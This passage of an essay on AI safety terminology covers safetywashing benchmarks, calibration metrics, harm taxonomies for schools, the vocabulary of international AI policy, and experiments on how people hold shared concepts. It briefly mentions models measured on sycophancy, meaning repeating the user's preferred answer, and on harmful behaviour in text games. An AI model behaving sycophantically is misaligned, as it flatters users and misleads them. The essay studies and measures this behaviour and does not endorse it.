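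The study first combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score for each model. These scores, calculated with a statistical method called principal component analysis, captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For each safety test, the study then calculated how closely the models' ranking on safety matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

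| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
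| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer could therefore train a larger model, announce better results on the first four tests, and say little about the fifth, on sycophancy. Averaging the scores makes this easier. If a model gained 10 points on each of the first four tests and lost 20 on the fifth, its average "safety" score would still rise by 4 points.

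The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones. A test with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it is more capable still misleads fewer people, but its better score is poor evidence that safety research worked.

Even a technical term such as "calibration" can hide a difference. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration for language models. The measure based on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation.

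Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 50% confidence and is right half the time, and another answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²). Someone who reported the second model's lower score as better calibration would be describing better accuracy.

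Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety research by goals that are measurably separate from general progress in AI capabilities. This conflicts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception. Under that conception, a project to make a medical model more accurate so that fewer patients are misdiagnosed would count as safety research, because it aims to reduce harm. Ren and colleagues would probably classify it as ordinary capabilities research.

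Both papers say that the wrong definition encourages safetywashing, but they describe different forms of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies will talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Ren and colleagues fear that companies will present a more capable model as a safer one. A company could do either, and a definition of the field would not prevent it unless somebody also asked which harm had decreased. The two papers support each other on bias. Most of the bias tests correlated only weakly with capability, so the stricter definition would keep bias in the field, whereas a definition based on catastrophes would exclude it.

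A broad term may also let opponents use an objection to one part of a field against the whole field. Ren and colleagues list, without endorsing it, the objection that research on bias is a "political Trojan horse" whose demand for equity is political and not scientific. If bias is part of "AI safety", someone who accepts this objection can use it against tests for biological weapons too. David Krueger's account of how critics tied AI safety to "wokeness" suggests that this has happened, though he is only one insider. The breadth of the term had earlier helped make worries about extinction respectable, so people with those worries may have both gained and lost from it.

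### Harms that look different in a school

Lists of AI harms have to be general for many organisations to use them, but this can make them a poor guide to any particular place. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that each sector has to restate the list in its own terms. They take the idea from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights. In "vernacularization", the community itself reworks a principle to fit its own values and customs, whereas specialists translating the principle look for matching words.

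A general taxonomy defines misinformation as false, low-quality or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. The version for schools replaces this category with "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms". If an AI tutor teaches a wrong method, the student may fail a class and stop trusting the teacher, who may get the blame for the software's mistake. The new category also seems to cover an AI system that marks a correct answer wrong, which is unfair to the student even if nobody ends up with a false belief.

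A curator who recorded the school's category as "narrower" than the general one would count bad marking as misinformation, so "related" would be the safer link.

The example is convincing, but Kennedy and Vargas Campos produced it from research on education, even though they say communities have to lead the process. They call it one plausible result, and they did not test whether a school with its own list prevents more harm. They acknowledge that the process takes time and money, and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part. They would keep general taxonomies as a starting point and for framing law and policy. That seems right, because a ministry could not compare schools if each had its own categories and nobody linked them.

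### The same words in international documents

Governments often agree more easily on words than on what they want from AI. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 documents published between 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from EU bodies and one each from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand and identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. Topic modelling of all 13 documents then found 26 topics shared by the EU and non-EU documents.

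Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that international bodies share terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" but attach different values to them. This is plausible, but their method cannot really establish it. A program can detect that two documents discuss human rights without comparing what each says governments should do about them.

Findings on emphasis indirectly support the idea that a shared term can hide a difference. Accountability was a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018, but later EU documents focus less on it and more on compliance and enforcement. UNESCO and the Council of Europe pay more attention to vulnerable groups than the OECD, the G20 and the United Nations do. Two bodies could therefore both call for trustworthy AI and disagree about whom it should protect first.

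Delaram Golpayegani and colleagues recommend that institutions state the values behind their terms and publish shared vocabularies in formats such as SKOS. Golpayegani also helped develop one such vocabulary, the AI Risk Ontology. A formal vocabulary can record that two institutions use "trustworthy" differently, but the institutions would still have to negotiate over the difference.

### People expect others to mean the same thing

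Shared terms cause trouble mainly when people do not notice that they mean different things by them. Psychological experiments suggest that people often fail to notice, even with ordinary nouns.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States for *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each person judged which of two items was more similar to one target, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Each question appeared twice, and people also guessed how many others out of 100 would agree with them.

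People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random, but they agreed with one another only about half the time. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people who answered alike, allowing for inconsistent answers, and estimated that there are at least 10 to 30 variants of each concept in the population. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a concept ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

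The guesses matter most for terminology. People generally expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%.

The two officials who agreed to fund "AI security" may therefore have made a common mistake. People may produce what Lasser-Chere and colleagues call counterfeit boundary objects by default when they do not check. However, the participants were members of the public, and professionals who know that another field has its own vocabulary might be more careful. But expertise could also make the differences larger. *Avoiding Conflict* describes how speakers of the same language can know different things about its words because their expertise differs.

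Many of these differences are harmless. People who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still understand which animal the word "penguin" refers to.

### Can a shared label bring concepts together?

Using the same word may also make people think more alike. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) had 129 students arrange unfamiliar shapes of two visibly different kinds on a screen by similarity. Beforehand, one group saw the shapes while hearing the nonsense words "talp" and "gek", another saw them while hearing white noise, and a third did not see them.

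Suffill and colleagues measured how closely each person's arrangement matched those of others in the same group. The average correlation was 0.20 with labels, 0.12 with noise and 0.11 without preparation. In a second experiment, with 122 people and shapes based on circles and squares, the figures were 0.35, 0.27 and 0.21. Shared labels therefore made people's arrangements more alike, although nobody had defined or discussed the words.

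In the first experiment, the labels worked by making people's arrangements more categorical. People put talps closer to other talps, and geks closer to other geks, relative to the distance between talps and geks. In the second experiment, this explained only part of the labels' effect. More categorical arrangements help if the difference between talps and geks is the one that matters, but they could do harm if somebody needs to tell two talps apart. If these experiments are any guide, calling both robustness and alignment "safety" could make people agree more but notice the difference between the two less.

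The nonsense words had no previous meaning, whereas AI researchers already have firm ideas about "safety". Two earlier experiments that Suffill and colleagues describe suggest that common goals and conversation help people form similar categories. In one, labels for pictures of mountains brought people's categories closer together only if they were trying to coordinate. In the other, pairs who talked while building a LEGO model later sorted the pieces more consistently than pairs who built it without talking.

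None of these experiments measured whether a glossary improves joint work. *AI Security Priorities* proposes testing whether definitions improve comprehension, but people can pass a quiz on a definition and still apply it differently. A better test would randomly assign pairs of safety and ethics researchers to plan an evaluation of the emergency-department model with or without a glossary. Each researcher would then say separately which borderline cases the plan covers. If the glossary worked, partners who had it would agree more often than those who didn't.

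### Conditions for sharing a term

The experiments and the earlier cases in physics, trade and medicine suggest some conditions under which groups can safely share a term. These conditions are inferences, and nobody seems to have tested them together.

A difference in meaning is harmless if it would not change what anyone does, as with the Colombian peasant's baptised banknote. A difference that would change a decision is still tolerable if the groups are likely to notice it in time, as the geometers and string theorists did when their numbers did not match.

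These conditions fit into a rough calculation. Let *b* be what people save each time they use the common term, *d* the share of uses in which the meanings differ enough to change a decision, *u* the probability that nobody notices in time, and *c* the cost of a mistake that goes unnoticed. Sharing the term is worthwhile on average if

*b* > *d* × *u* × *c*.

Suppose a common term saves two hours of explanation per use, the difference in meaning matters in one use out of 20, and people overlook it half the time when it matters. If each mistake wastes 40 hours, the expected loss is one hour per use (0.05 × 0.5 × 40), so the term is worth sharing. At 400 hours per mistake, the expected loss is 10 hours, which outweighs the saving. The loss has to include harm to people outside the conversation. Otherwise the trade in Macao would count as worthwhile because both sides were content, even though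 the child was harmed.

"Incident" works as a shared term when engineers exchange descriptions of what went wrong, because readers can see what happened and decide whether it concerns them. It can mislead in statistics, because the European and Californian laws count different events. Suppose regulators reported 40 serious incidents in Europe and 10 critical safety incidents in California. A journalist might conclude that AI is more dangerous in Europe, when the totals differ because the Californian definition leaves out most discrimination, which the totals alone would not show. A common form could record what happened, who was harmed and which legal definitions the event meets, so that people could use one word and still count the events under each definition separately.

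"Safety" works well as the name of a conference or an advisory panel, which is meant to bring together people with different concerns. A misunderstanding there does little harm, and discussion may expose it. The case for the Safety Conception is strongest in these settings. The same breadth is risky in a test score, and in a budget, where one kind of work can use up all the money. A foundation could prevent this by naming the harms it wants to reduce and reporting on each one separately. The term is riskier still when a company tells a hospital that its model "is safe", because the patients have no chance to ask what the company means.

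Engineers who test for different changes can safely share the term **"robustness"** if each specifies the metric and the changes. The term can mislead as a heading meant to include alignment, as the CoinRun agent showed. Broad use of "robustness" does little to bring people together, unlike broad use of "safety", and the precise version is short. An auditor can replace "the model is robust" with "the ranking still matches the nurses' order at three other hospitals", and a doctor reading this could then ask whether the nurses' order was right.
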